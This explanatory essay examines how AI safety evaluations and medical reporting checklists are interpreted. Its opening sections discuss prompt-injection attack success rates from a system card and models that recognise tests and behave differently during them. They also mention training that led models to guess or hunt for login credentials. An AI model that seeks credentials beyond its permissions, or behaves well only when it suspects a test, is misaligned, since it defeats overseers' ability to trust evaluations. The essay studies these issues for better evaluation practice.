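Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives readers much of what they need to interpret its attack success rates. The two names refer to the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Several of the tests measure resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads during a task.

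In the coding test, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. When Fable 5.1 had no extra layer of protection, the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent 9.26% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in all 40. The model's weaknesses must therefore have been concentrated in some scenarios, which readers could not tell from either figure alone.

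The two figures can also rank models differently. In a test with 14 computer-use scenarios, the attacker succeeded twice against Fable 5.1, in two scenarios, and five times against Claude Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 looks safer by the share of attempts that succeeded (0.07% against 0.18%), but Opus 5 looks safer by the number of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. Anthropic treats the difference in success rates per attempt as indistinguishable from chance, which is sensible with so few successes.

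Gray Swan had trained the coding attacker on the same 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models. Anthropic did this deliberately and describes the test as more permissive to attackers than real conditions. The overlap makes the models look less safe than they would against an attacker who had never seen the scenarios. Training on the test set would disqualify a result in most of machine learning, but here the attacker was trained on it, not the models being tested. In a separate test of web browsing, Anthropic used 110 environments that it describes as "never seen during training", and the attacker succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1. The two rates aren't directly comparable because they come from different tasks and very different attackers.

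A stronger version of the coding attacker reversed the ranking of the two models. The original attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1, so Opus 5 looked safer. The stronger version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. The scenarios were the same and both attackers are called Shade, so a report that named only the models and the test could have supported either conclusion.

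Even the name "Fable 5.1" needs explaining here, because the product passes a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a safety filter detects a possible cybersecurity risk. In the test with the original attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 itself answered only 369, and no attack succeeded on those. The 9.26% is the right figure for a customer who wants to know how safe the product is, but it mostly measures the older model. Anthropic explains this next to the results, though the table lists the score under "Claude Fable 5.1".

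The card also corrects an incorrect label. In earlier cards, some runs described as "without thinking" had let the model reason before it answered, because the default settings had changed. Gray Swan discovered the mistake.

### Tests that guide training

A test of behaviour can lose some of its value even if none of its items enter the training data. If developers use the results to decide what to fix, the test partly shapes each new version of the model.

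This was the subject of a public exchange in 2025 about Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested many snapshots, or versions of the models from different points in training, and generally ran all its catastrophic-risk tests on each one. During its tests of harmful requests, according to the card, in-house experts "promptly shared findings with the finetuning team", which could then improve later versions.

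A critic argued that a process like this guarantees a model that passes the tests, because the developer keeps going until one does. Passing is then weak evidence of good behaviour in general. The released model might have learned to behave well only in situations like those in the tests, or it might recognise tests and behave well only during them. It might also be the first version that happened to pass. The critic wanted Anthropic to keep some tests out of the process, or at least to use them much less often.

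The formula for repeated attacks shows why the last possibility matters. Suppose a fault survives every attempt to fix it, and each round of tests has an independent 20% chance of missing it. If the developer tests up to five versions and releases the first that passes, the chance of releasing a faulty model is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, even though the developer could accurately say that its tests catch the fault 80% of the time.

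People who had helped write the card disputed this description. They said it fitted some ordinary behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, but they had not trained the model to pass a fixed set of tests for deception. Much of the work was searching for new ways to make the model misbehave, which is harder to overfit than a fixed list of questions. They agreed that the same worry returns if a developer keeps adjusting a model until its best testers find nothing.

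They also acknowledged that they had not kept training and testing completely separate. They had not deliberately set any test aside until the end, but when they had used a lot of information from one test in training, they gave more weight to others. This is a reasonable way to limit the problem, but outsiders can't tell how well it worked unless the developer discloses which results influenced training.

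The replies added that the behavioural assessment was never meant to prove the model safe. The case for release rested mainly on the tests of dangerous abilities, together with protections against misuse. As a precaution, Anthropic had given its decision-makers the scores from all the snapshots, so they could see if an earlier version was more capable than the final one. It couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. Repeated testing is less of a worry for this argument because keeping every version's scores tends to overstate the danger, although weak elicitation would still have understated it.

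By September 2026, Anthropic was describing the separation more precisely. In the alignment section of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, it states that, except where clearly marked, no evaluation uses "the same tooling, prompts, or fine-grained scenario designs" as training. Many of the evaluations also cover behaviour that the company doesn't directly target in training.

This wording is much more informative than "held-out" because it specifies what Anthropic kept apart. Broadly similar situations could still appear in both training and tests. Anthropic also continued testing throughout post-training, and the wording doesn't settle whether developers used the results to adjust the model, the question raised in 2025.

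The card's own use of "held-out" is less clear. During training, some computer-use tasks had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and Anthropic reports that related behaviour spread to "held-out environments". It measured this in environments that had not shown the problem in training. Readers can't tell from that wording whether the environments were absent from training or were used in training but didn't have the fault. The test was useful either way, because every released Claude model in it tried to guess or find credentials in every task. But only a test in environments absent from training would show that the behaviour carries over to unfamiliar ones.

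A model may also recognise a completely new test as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. For each transcript from an automated audit, an investigator looked for signs inside the model that it believed it was being tested, and a judge model gave a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant the signs were connected to a concrete choice the model had made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

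A search of the training data can't detect this problem, because it can occur even if the model has never seen the scenario before. The likely direction of the error again depends on the test. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, and so will one that hides a dangerous ability. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The 43% is therefore a reason to be less confident in the audit, but it isn't enough to work out how to adjust the results.

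### How safety papers support "no contamination"

Researchers who build safety filters have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They can usually check the data they used to fine-tune their own model, but they often draw broader conclusions than their method allows.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a model to review an AI agent's plans before the agent carries them out. They tested it on two existing sets of safety tasks and searched their fine-tuning data for runs of words that also appear in those sets. Short runs overlapped, as expected, but the overlap was 0% for runs of ten and 13 words. They concluded that their results reflect "generalization rather than memorization".

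The search supports the narrower claim that the fine-tuning data contained no long passages copied from the tests. Such searches tend to miss reworded copies, which matters more than usual here because Sun and colleagues collected their training tasks from other safety benchmarks and had a language model rewrite many of them. The search also left out the much larger body of text that their starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, had already trained on.

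A stronger check would be to find training tasks close in meaning to the test tasks, remove them, retrain the model and compare the scores. If the score barely changed, the removed tasks could not explain much of the original result. The cost of retraining is a serious obstacle for a large language model, but much less so for a small safety filter.

A Polish team used a simpler method and found a much more obvious overlap. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a classifier to detect five kinds of harmful text, such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm. Before testing it on six public benchmarks, they checked whether any test item was identical to a training item, ignoring capitalization and spacing. The classifier's training data contained 899 of the 900 items in PL-Guard, a carefully labelled Polish safety benchmark, and 765 of the 900 items in a version designed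 to be harder to classify.

Górski and colleagues had collected training data from many sources, including PL-Guard's test sets. On this benchmark, their classifier wrongly flagged only 1.0% of safe texts, compared with 5.5% in another dataset, and its score didn't drop on the harder version. They excluded both versions of PL-Guard from their results and reported the mistake. If they hadn't checked, they could have published a nearly perfect score on a respected benchmark, and people who relied on the filter would have thought it safer than it was.

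They removed the matching items from two other benchmarks, 149 of 1,000 in one and 461 of 24,000 in the other, and found no matches in the remaining two. They explain that the method establishes "exact-text disjointness, not independence". One of the benchmarks comes from the same collection of texts as part of their data, so near-copies could have passed the check.

None of the 520 harmful prompts in *Gadzi Język*, the main benchmark used by Górski and colleagues, was in the training data, and they call their main result "therefore uncontaminated". But they had noticed that most of the benchmark's prompts were phrased as commands, and they generated 812 training examples in a similar style. They also used benchmark scores to choose which language model to build on, and then to select their best classifier. They disclose all of this and warn that the selection biases their estimates. By the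 strict standard that Lones and Baygin and colleagues apply, the benchmark had become part of the development process.

On one of the two overall measures for *Gadzi Język*, the classifier beat its main competitor by a small but statistically significant margin. Górski and colleagues also compared the two systems on four other public benchmarks without further tuning, and each did better on two. When they added two more filters to the comparison, theirs led on only one of the four. The benchmarks use different definitions of harmful text, so the weaker results don't show how much the selection had helped. But a buyer who relied on the "uncontaminated" score alone would have expected too much from the filter on other kinds of text.

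## Whether reporting checklists improved clinical trial reports

Górski and colleagues chose to disclose how their tests overlapped with their training data. Reporting checklists are meant to make such disclosures routine, and medicine has had one for randomised trials, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), since 1996. Hundreds of journals endorse it, and it includes a diagram showing how many participants entered the trial, dropped out and were counted in the analysis. Research on CONSORT and similar checklists suggests that asking authors to fill one in does little to improve reports, but that having someone check their answers may help a good deal.

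### What one item asks for

In a randomised trial, chance determines which patients get the new treatment. This prevents bias only if the staff who enrol patients can't tell which treatment the next patient will get. A doctor who believes in a new drug, and knows the next patient enrolled will get it, might wait to enrol someone likely to recover. Keeping upcoming assignments secret is called allocation concealment. It differs from blinding, which applies only after assignment.

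Suppose a drug has no effect, and 30% of severely ill patients die, compared with 10% of mildly ill ones. If half the patients in both the drug group and the comparison group are severely ill, 20% of each group will die. But if doctors steer patients so that 60% of the drug group and only 40% of the comparison group are mildly ill, the death rates will be 18% and 22%, and the drug will appear to save lives.

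Under CONSORT, authors should report how they carried out the random assignment and how they concealed it. A report that says only that patients "were randomised" gives neither, and adding detail doesn't always help. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) quotes a trial in which "a card was picked blindly for each participant". This doesn't explain how the researchers kept the assignment secret or whether they made it before treatment began. A full report might state that a pharmacist who never met the patients sealed the assignments in numbered, opaque envelopes, and that staff opened the next envelope only after enrolling a patient. "Randomised" has much the same weakness as "held-out", because readers learn that there was a safeguard but not who could have got around it.

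*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest version of the checklist, which has 30 items. Item 18 covers allocation concealment, and item 19 covers whether the staff who enrolled patients or assigned treatments had access to the random sequence. New items cover data sharing, authors' conflicts of interest, missing data and how staff actually delivered the treatment. Hopewell and colleagues stress that CONSORT is not a tool for assessing quality. Authors could satisfy item 19 by reporting that staff could see every upcoming assignment, although their trial would be badly flawed. The studies below tested earlier versions of the checklist.

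### Journals that endorsed CONSORT

The best-known evidence comes from a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) gathered 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. One of its main comparisons was between journals that endorsed CONSORT and journals that did not. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, and five of those differences were significant at the strict 1% level. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result in 27 tests on average, so it is unlikely to explain all five.

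Trial reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT described allocation concealment adequately 1.81 times as often as those in other journals (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals* (Shamseer, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) gives the percentages behind this ratio as 45% in endorsing journals and 22% in the others. These don't divide to exactly 1.81 because the review pooled the results of separate evaluations. So even in endorsing journals, most trial reports did not adequately describe this basic safeguard.

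This is weak evidence that endorsement caused the improvement, because none of the evaluations assigned journals or papers to CONSORT at random. Journals that endorse it may also have stricter editors, or attract larger research teams with their own statisticians. Comparing a journal before and after endorsement avoids some of these problems, but reporting may have been improving anyway. Three of the review's authors disclosed that they had led the development of CONSORT. Hopewell and colleagues, who include two of those three, accept in the 2025 statement that "a causal effect cannot be proven".

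*Poor reporting quality of randomized controlled trials comparing treatments of COVID-19* (2023) reports that early COVID-19 treatment trials followed the CONSORT checklist more closely in journals that endorsed it, but that this link became less clear after adjustment for other factors. Trials whose authors mentioned CONSORT still had fuller reports after the adjustment. The checklist may have helped those authors, or careful authors may be more likely to mention it.

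Endorsement also often meant little in practice. In their Cochrane review, Turner and colleagues counted a journal as an endorser even if it only recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors, and they had too little information to assess whether editors enforced it. Shamseer and colleagues read the instructions of 168 leading journals in 2014 and found that 106 mentioned CONSORT, but only 44 of these required authors to use it and 38 required a completed checklist. The Cochrane review may therefore understate what an enforced checklist could achieve. It may also overstate what endorsement achieved, because the endorsing journals differed from the others in other ways.

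Later work has not settled the question. According to *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* (2024), Stevens and colleagues reviewed the evidence on nine reporting guidelines and found no conclusive link between endorsement and completeness. Part of the problem is that few developers test their guidelines. *Does journal endorsement of reporting guidelines influence the completeness of reporting* (Shamseer, Stevens and colleagues, 2012) cites a survey of the developers of 30 guidelines, in which only five had formally evaluated their effect on reporting.

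### Fuller reports over time

Trial reports have become fuller since the 1990s. The clearest change is that many more now include the participant flow diagram that CONSORT recommends. *Are Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Improving over Time?*, a review of 284 trials in high-impact journals, found the diagram in 6.5% of reports from 1995 and 84.4% of those from 2010. So large a rise is hard to explain without CONSORT. But the diagram is also the easiest item to enforce, because an editor can see at a glance that it is missing.

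Other items improved less. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare 21,041 open-access trial reports with CONSORT. On average, reports from 1966 to 1990 included 27.3% of the items, and those from 2010 to 2024 included 57.0%. The average was already 33.9% in the 1990s, and CONSORT did not exist for most of that decade, so the checklist can't account for the whole rise. Over the full period, only 16.1% of reports described how the researchers had concealed the allocation.

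That 16.1% is well below the Cochrane review's figures of 45% and 22%. The trials came from different periods, and the judges applied different standards. Srinivasan and colleagues also acknowledge that their model made mistakes. People who checked its work on 70 articles rated 81% of its assessments correct and another 10% partly correct. Completeness figures are therefore hard to compare between studies, even for the same checklist item.

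Fuller reports don't necessarily mean better trials. Vinkers, Lamberink and colleagues (2021), in *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials*, used software to estimate the risk of bias from poor allocation concealment. The estimate fell from 62.8% for trials published in the early 1990s to 50.9% for those published from 2010 to 2018. But the software puts "high" and "unclear" risk in the same category. If researchers had always used sealed envelopes but only later began to mention them, the estimated risk would have fallen without any change in how they ran their trials.

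### Asking for a checklist

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of a checklist from the effects of better journals and general progress. The largest such experiment tested ARRIVE, a checklist for animal research. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines*, randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. For half of them, the journal told authors that the manuscript could not go forward without a completed checklist giving the page on which each item appeared, but it let the manuscript through if they ignored two requests. Nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts. Authors, reviewers and the academic editors handling the papers did not know about the experiment.

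The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Two trained assessors, who did not know which group a paper belonged to, scored each one, and a third settled their disagreements. No paper in either group met every requirement. The median paper satisfied 39.5% of the relevant items when the journal had asked for a checklist and 36.8% when it had not. Only one of the 38 items improved significantly. The share of papers that adequately described how the animals were kept rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. The requests also added three days to the median time papers spent in the editorial office.

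The main test, full compliance, was so demanding that the journal had expected almost no papers to pass it. The results for single items are more informative, and they are consistent with some benefit. In an analysis that Hair and colleagues had not planned in advance, 41.5% of papers in the checklist group stated whether the researchers had assigned animals at random, compared with 29.1% of the other papers. But reports in the checklist group were still far from complete, even though more than 90% of authors in that group sent in a checklist.

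Other researchers tried to make the request more useful. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting of randomised trials*, gave authors at 46 journals a checklist tailored to their type of trial while they were revising their papers. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, provided a writing template containing the checklist items at an earlier stage. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, emailed reviewers the ten most important and poorly reported items and asked them to look for these in the manuscript. They ran two experiments, one on trial results and one on trial protocols (the plans researchers write beforehand).

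The table shows the average share of the assessed items that each group reported adequately.

| Experiment | Papers assessed | With the tool or reminder | Without it | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored checklist (Hopewell and colleagues) | 197 | 51% | 47% | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| Reminder to reviewers, trial results (Speich and colleagues) | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
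| Reminder to reviewers, protocols (Speich and colleagues) | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Writing template (Struthers and colleagues) | 37 | 57% | 50% | 6.9 (−4.6 to 18.4) |

All four differences favour the intervention, so a small benefit is possible, but the first three experiments make a large one unlikely. Hopewell and colleagues had hoped for a 15-point improvement, which lies outside their interval. The template experiment can't rule out a useful effect, because only 37 of its 130 participants returned a manuscript. Struthers and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in which a CONSORT-based writing tool did improve reports. In that trial, students wrote parts of a paper from a published protocol in a supervised session, whereas authors working on their own papers have other things to attend to.

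### What authors put on their checklists

A completed checklist may also be wrong. Blanco and colleagues (2018) randomly selected 12 trials from three journals that publish authors' checklists alongside their papers. Six of the trials needed a CONSORT extension, a version for a particular kind of trial, such as one that randomises whole clinics instead of single patients. (CONSORT-AI, for trials of AI systems, is another extension.) None of the six used the right one. They then compared each of the other six papers with its checklist on six important items, and only one paper matched on all of them.

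The standard was strict, since information counted as partly inconsistent if it appeared in a different place from the one given on the checklist. Twelve papers are also too few to estimate reliably how often authors get this wrong. But the larger WebCONSORT experiment had similar problems. In more than a fifth of the trials, authors chose the wrong extension or missed one they needed. Hopewell and colleagues also had to exclude 127 of the 324 manuscripts, mostly because the study was not a randomised trial. Editors were supposed to invite only authors reporting randomised trials, so both editors and authors had evidently misapplied a basic medical research term.

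Blanco and colleagues suggest that authors may misunderstand what a checklist item requires, and that a completed checklist may falsely reassure editors and reviewers. Both problems would help explain why requests had so little effect. *A multiyear systematic survey of the quality of reporting for randomised trials* cites a 2012 remark by Doug Altman, one of the leaders of CONSORT, that endorsement without enforcement is useless.

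### Checking the answers

*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting of randomised trials* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) reports a small experiment on what checking adds. It included 24 manuscripts submitted to *BMJ Open*, all with a completed CONSORT checklist. For 12 of them, a PhD student who specialised in CONSORT checked the manuscript for eight important items and wrote the authors a list of specific requests, with examples of good reporting. The editor sent this list with the ordinary reviews. The other 12 received only ordinary peer review.

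After revision, the checked manuscripts reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items adequately, compared with 5.68 for the others. After adjustment for how complete the manuscripts were at the start, the difference was 1.43 items (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58), or about 18 percentage points. This was far more than any of the requests achieved. Six of the nine checked manuscripts that authors revised reported all eight items adequately.

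The editors had rejected three manuscripts from each group, so these had no revised versions to score. Blanco and colleagues counted the improvement of each as eight points minus its starting score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported trial is a kind of success. This is debatable, but the result doesn't depend on it, since the difference was larger, at 1.75 items, among the 18 revised manuscripts. The effect disappears only if the three rejected manuscripts in the checked group would not have improved at all and the three in the unchecked group would all have reached full marks. That is very unlikely, because none of the revised manuscripts in the unchecked group improved to full marks.

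A bigger limitation is that the experiment involved only one specialist and 24 papers at one journal. The assessors also scored only the eight items the specialist had asked about, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rest of the report improved. There is little other evidence from randomised trials. In an earlier trial, a statistician reviewed manuscripts against reporting guidelines. Blanco and colleagues describe the effect as slightly positive but smaller than expected. Speich and colleagues cite both trials as showing a "strong improvement" and urge journals to hire expert checkers. Their advice is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than "strong improvement" suggests.

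Expert checking is also slow. Checking eight items took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript, and the full list now has 30. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tested whether less experienced people could do it. They recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial, trained them online and gave each one a manuscript. A web tool broke the checklist items into simple yes-or-no questions. Chauvin and colleagues then compared both the junior researchers' answers and the comments from the journals' own reviewers with the judgement of experienced systematic reviewers.

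The junior researchers caught 86% of the incompletely reported items, while the journals' reviewers caught 20%. But the junior researchers also raised more false alarms, wrongly flagging 39 of every 100 properly reported items, compared with 23 for the journals' reviewers. The journals' reviewers were therefore no more likely to flag an incomplete item than a properly reported one. However, nobody had asked them to check these items one by one, and Chauvin and colleagues counted any item a reviewer didn't mention as approved.

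The study measured how well people spot gaps, and it did not randomly assign manuscripts to be checked. It shows that trained beginners can find most of the missing information, but it does not show that authors would then supply it. The false alarms would also take up authors' and editors' time, although an author can answer a mistaken request by pointing to the right paragraph.

### Whether fuller reports are easier to compare

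None of these studies measured whether trial results became easier to compare. The Cochrane review's 27 outcomes all concerned completeness, as did the results in the table above. In their 2012 plan for a review of many guidelines, Shamseer and colleagues listed completeness as the main outcome, followed by study quality and unwanted effects such as longer papers. They did not plan to examine whether readers could compare results more easily.

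In the study by Chauvin and colleagues, experts marked an item as incomplete only if the missing information would be a real barrier to a systematic review, which collects the trials on a question and often combines their results. Reporting that information removes one obstacle to comparing trials, but it doesn't make the trials themselves more alike.

Under item 14 of CONSORT 2025, authors should specify the measurement behind each outcome, how they expressed it, how they summarised it for a group, and when they took it. Suppose a trial of one blood pressure drug reports the average change in systolic pressure after 12 weeks, and a trial of another reports the share of patients whose pressure was below 140 after a year. Both reports fully satisfy item 14, yet a reader can't tell from the two results which drug works better. Researchers still choose what to measure and how to report it, because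 CONSORT makes no recommendations about how to design a trial.

Better reporting could make trials look less comparable by revealing differences in what they measured. If two papers said only that a drug "improved blood pressure control", a careless reader might compare them. To measure comparability directly, researchers could take trials of one condition from before and after journals began to enforce a checklist, and ask systematic reviewers how many results in each group they could legitimately combine. They would also need to find out what the trials actually measured, for instance from their protocols, to separate changes in the trials from changes in how they were described.

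Medicine has a different tool called a core outcome set, a short list of outcomes that specialists, usually together with patients, agree every trial of a condition should measure and report. Researchers can still measure other things. In rheumatoid arthritis, the set agreed in the early 1990s includes pain, physical function and the number of tender and swollen joints. If two trials both use it, readers can compare them on at least those outcomes.

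A core outcome set often specifies what to measure but not how. Two trials might both measure pain, one on a ten-point scale after a month and the other with a questionnaire after a year, so readers still need the details listed in item 14. Publishing a core outcome set, like publishing CONSORT, also did not ensure that researchers would follow it. Most rheumatoid arthritis trials now measure the agreed outcomes, but in many other fields researchers seldom use the set that exists for their condition.

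## Whether checklists improved reports of medical AI and machine learning

Checklists for AI research are newer than CONSORT, and the evidence about them is weaker. The studies below either compare papers from before and after a checklist appeared or count how many checklist items papers satisfy. None assigned a checklist at random.

### Medical AI before and after TRIPOD+AI

TRIPOD+AI, published in April 2024, lists what researchers should report about a model that predicts a patient's diagnosis or outcome. It has a separate list for abstracts, which are often all that a doctor reads. In *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, Singh (2025; not the Singh behind the ConTAM study) checked four items from that list in 522 abstracts on AI in orthopaedics, 214 from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI was published and 308 from the 18 months after.

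| What the abstract reports | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The measure of performance | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Numbers of participants and of outcome events | 32.7% | 39.9% |
| Participants, counted separately | 82.2% | 75.0% |
| Outcome events, counted separately | 36.0% | 44.5% |
| Performance with a confidence interval or similar | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| All four items | 0% | 0% |

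An outcome event is a case of whatever the model predicts, such as an infection after surgery. The number of events matters because if only eight of the 1,000 patients in a test had an infection, readers can learn little about how well the model spots infections.

None of the changes was statistically significant. There may still have been some improvement in the second row, where the figures imply a 95% interval for the change of roughly −1 to 16 points. For confidence intervals, an improvement of more than five points is unlikely by the same calculation.

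Eighteen months may have been too short to show an effect, since many of the later studies were probably finished, and perhaps submitted, before TRIPOD+AI came out. One person rated all the abstracts, and the full papers may contain details that the abstracts left out. Singh concludes that publishing a guideline is not enough and that journals should build checklists into their submission systems. Singh also says that mandatory checklists significantly improve reports, citing a before-and-after study at one surgical journal and a 2012 article by Shamseer and colleagues, which was only the plan for a review. In the randomised experiment at *PLOS ONE*, a mandatory checklist changed very little.

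*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) examined 53 studies of models that predict how ill COVID-19 patients will become. The 31 studies that used conventional statistics met an average of 38.1% of the items in the original TRIPOD, and the 22 that used machine learning met an average of 28.4% of those in TRIPOD+AI. All 53 were published between 2020 and 2023, before TRIPOD+AI came out, so none could have followed it. The 28.4% is therefore a baseline for later studies and does not measure the guideline's effect.

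The two groups were assessed with different checklists, so the gap between them does not show that machine learning researchers write worse reports. For example, 30 of the 31 conventional studies satisfied TRIPOD's item on interpreting the results. None of the 22 machine learning studies satisfied the corresponding item in TRIPOD+AI, probably because authors must also discuss fairness to satisfy it.

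Scores on the same checklist can differ a lot. *Artificial Intelligence in bone Metastases* (van der Linden, Vavliakis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 92 studies of AI for cancer that has spread to the bones. The 44 studies that predicted survival satisfied a median of 73% of TRIPOD's items, nearly twice the average in the COVID-19 review. Researchers studying bone metastases may have written fuller reports than people working in a pandemic, but the two reviews also scored papers differently. The 37 imaging studies satisfied a median of 57% of the items in CLAIM, the checklist for AI in medical imaging, and none explained how the researchers had chosen their sample size.

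The bone cancer review also used its completeness scores to help judge whether models were fit for clinical use, which is doubtful because those scores measure only how much a study discloses. A model passed if its study reported at least 70% of the checklist items and scored at least 10 out of 16 on a separate usefulness scale, which covers accuracy and sample size. Nine models passed.

### Whether anyone counted the meanings of "validation"

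None of these completeness scores measures whether authors used "validation" and "test" consistently. The COVID-19 review has the closest evidence, with results for two relevant TRIPOD+AI items. Only one of the 22 machine learning studies fully reported how the researchers used their data, including whether they divided it. Two of the 22 fully reported how the data for developing the model differed from the data for evaluating it. Partheniadis and colleagues gave no credit for partial reporting, so some of the other papers may have contained most of the information.

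An author could satisfy both items with either field's meaning of "validation", or switch between them. The bone cancer review's scoring has the same ambiguity. It gives two points for internal validation to studies that used "Bootstrapping or training/validation". Under that wording, a study with a training set and a validation set would earn the points whether it used the validation set for tuning or for the final test.

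Measuring consistency would take a different kind of review. For each paper, two people could independently record which data the authors called "validation", what they did with it, and whether the meaning changed between the abstract and the methods. Comparing the results for papers from before and after TRIPOD+AI would show whether its switch from "validation" to "evaluation" made any difference.

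### Checklists at machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring authors to complete a checklist when they submitted a paper. They had to answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions such as whether the paper clearly defined its measures. NeurIPS also began asking for the code behind accepted papers and invited volunteers to try to reproduce their results.

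Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers were useful for judging the paper. The others included reviewers who had not read them. The answers were not always reliable. About 40% of submissions claimed to provide code, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those, though some reviewers may have overlooked code that was there. In 87% of submissions, authors said they had clearly defined their measures, but in 36% they said error bars did not apply to their results. The 36% figure is hard to believe for a conference dominated by experiments.

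The share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. The checklist and the request for code were introduced at the same time, so it isn't possible to tell how much the checklist contributed. Pineau and colleagues write that they lack conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers, and list the accuracy of authors' answers among the questions still to study.

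In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed the checklists for 10,405 papers submitted to four conferences on natural language processing (NLP) in 2020 and 2021. The conferences required authors to fill in the checklist but allowed them to answer "no" for any information their paper left out.

Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were generally more likely to be accepted, perhaps because careful researchers both write better papers and report more. But the 664 papers with a "yes" for every item, about 6% of the total, had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below average, depending on the conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked everything to get through the form. They did not check the papers, so this is a guess, but it is plausible because few papers would have every item on a list that covers new data,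 links to code and the number of trial runs.

The study compared accepted papers with 50 papers from a 2018 conference, before the checklist existed. Eight of ten items were more common in the later papers. However, other researchers had assessed the 2018 papers, while the later figures came from authors describing their own work. Self-reporting could have inflated the later figures substantially. Authors claimed to link to code in 45.9% of submissions, but if reviewers would have confirmed the same share of these claims as at NeurIPS, the true figure was about 33%. After the apparent rise, the answers hardly changed from one conference to the next.

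The NLP checklist includes an item on "Details of train/validation/test splits", and authors answered "yes" for 91.7% of submissions with a new dataset. An author could answer "yes" after reporting only that 80% of the data was for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. A reader would still not know whether text from the same writer or website appeared in all three parts.

The other item asks authors to report the validation score that corresponds to each test score. This item is more useful because authors have to keep the tuning and test sets separate to answer it, and readers can see how much the score drops between them. According to Magnusson and colleagues, authors seem to have reported validation scores more often after the checklist appeared. This is the best sign in any of these studies that a checklist changed how researchers report tuning and testing, although it also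 relies on what authors say they did.

The conferences kept the completed checklists private, so readers of the published papers could not see the answers. Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the checklists, with a reference to the section of the paper that supports each answer, which would let readers check any "yes" they doubted. The organisers of the ACL 2023 conference planned to do this.

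### STREAM's six groups of questions

Outsiders can score a model report against STREAM, the 2025 checklist for reports that cover chemical and biological tests, so the result need not depend on what the developer ticked. Each of the checklist's 28 questions has a minimum answer, worth half a point, and a full answer, worth one. Only information in the model report itself counts, so a report gets no credit for human experts' scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

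McCaslin and colleagues drafted the questions, revised them after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies, and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Questions | What a full answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the model and how; which scores would show that it has or lacks the ability; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions; changes to the benchmark's usual method; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how reliably |
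| Model elicitation | 3 | The versions tested; the safeguards active during the test; the prompts, tools, extra training and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; their uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | The scores, qualifications and working conditions of human experts, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison |
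| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk; what results would have changed it; expected progress in the coming months; how long staff had to consider the results; any disagreements |

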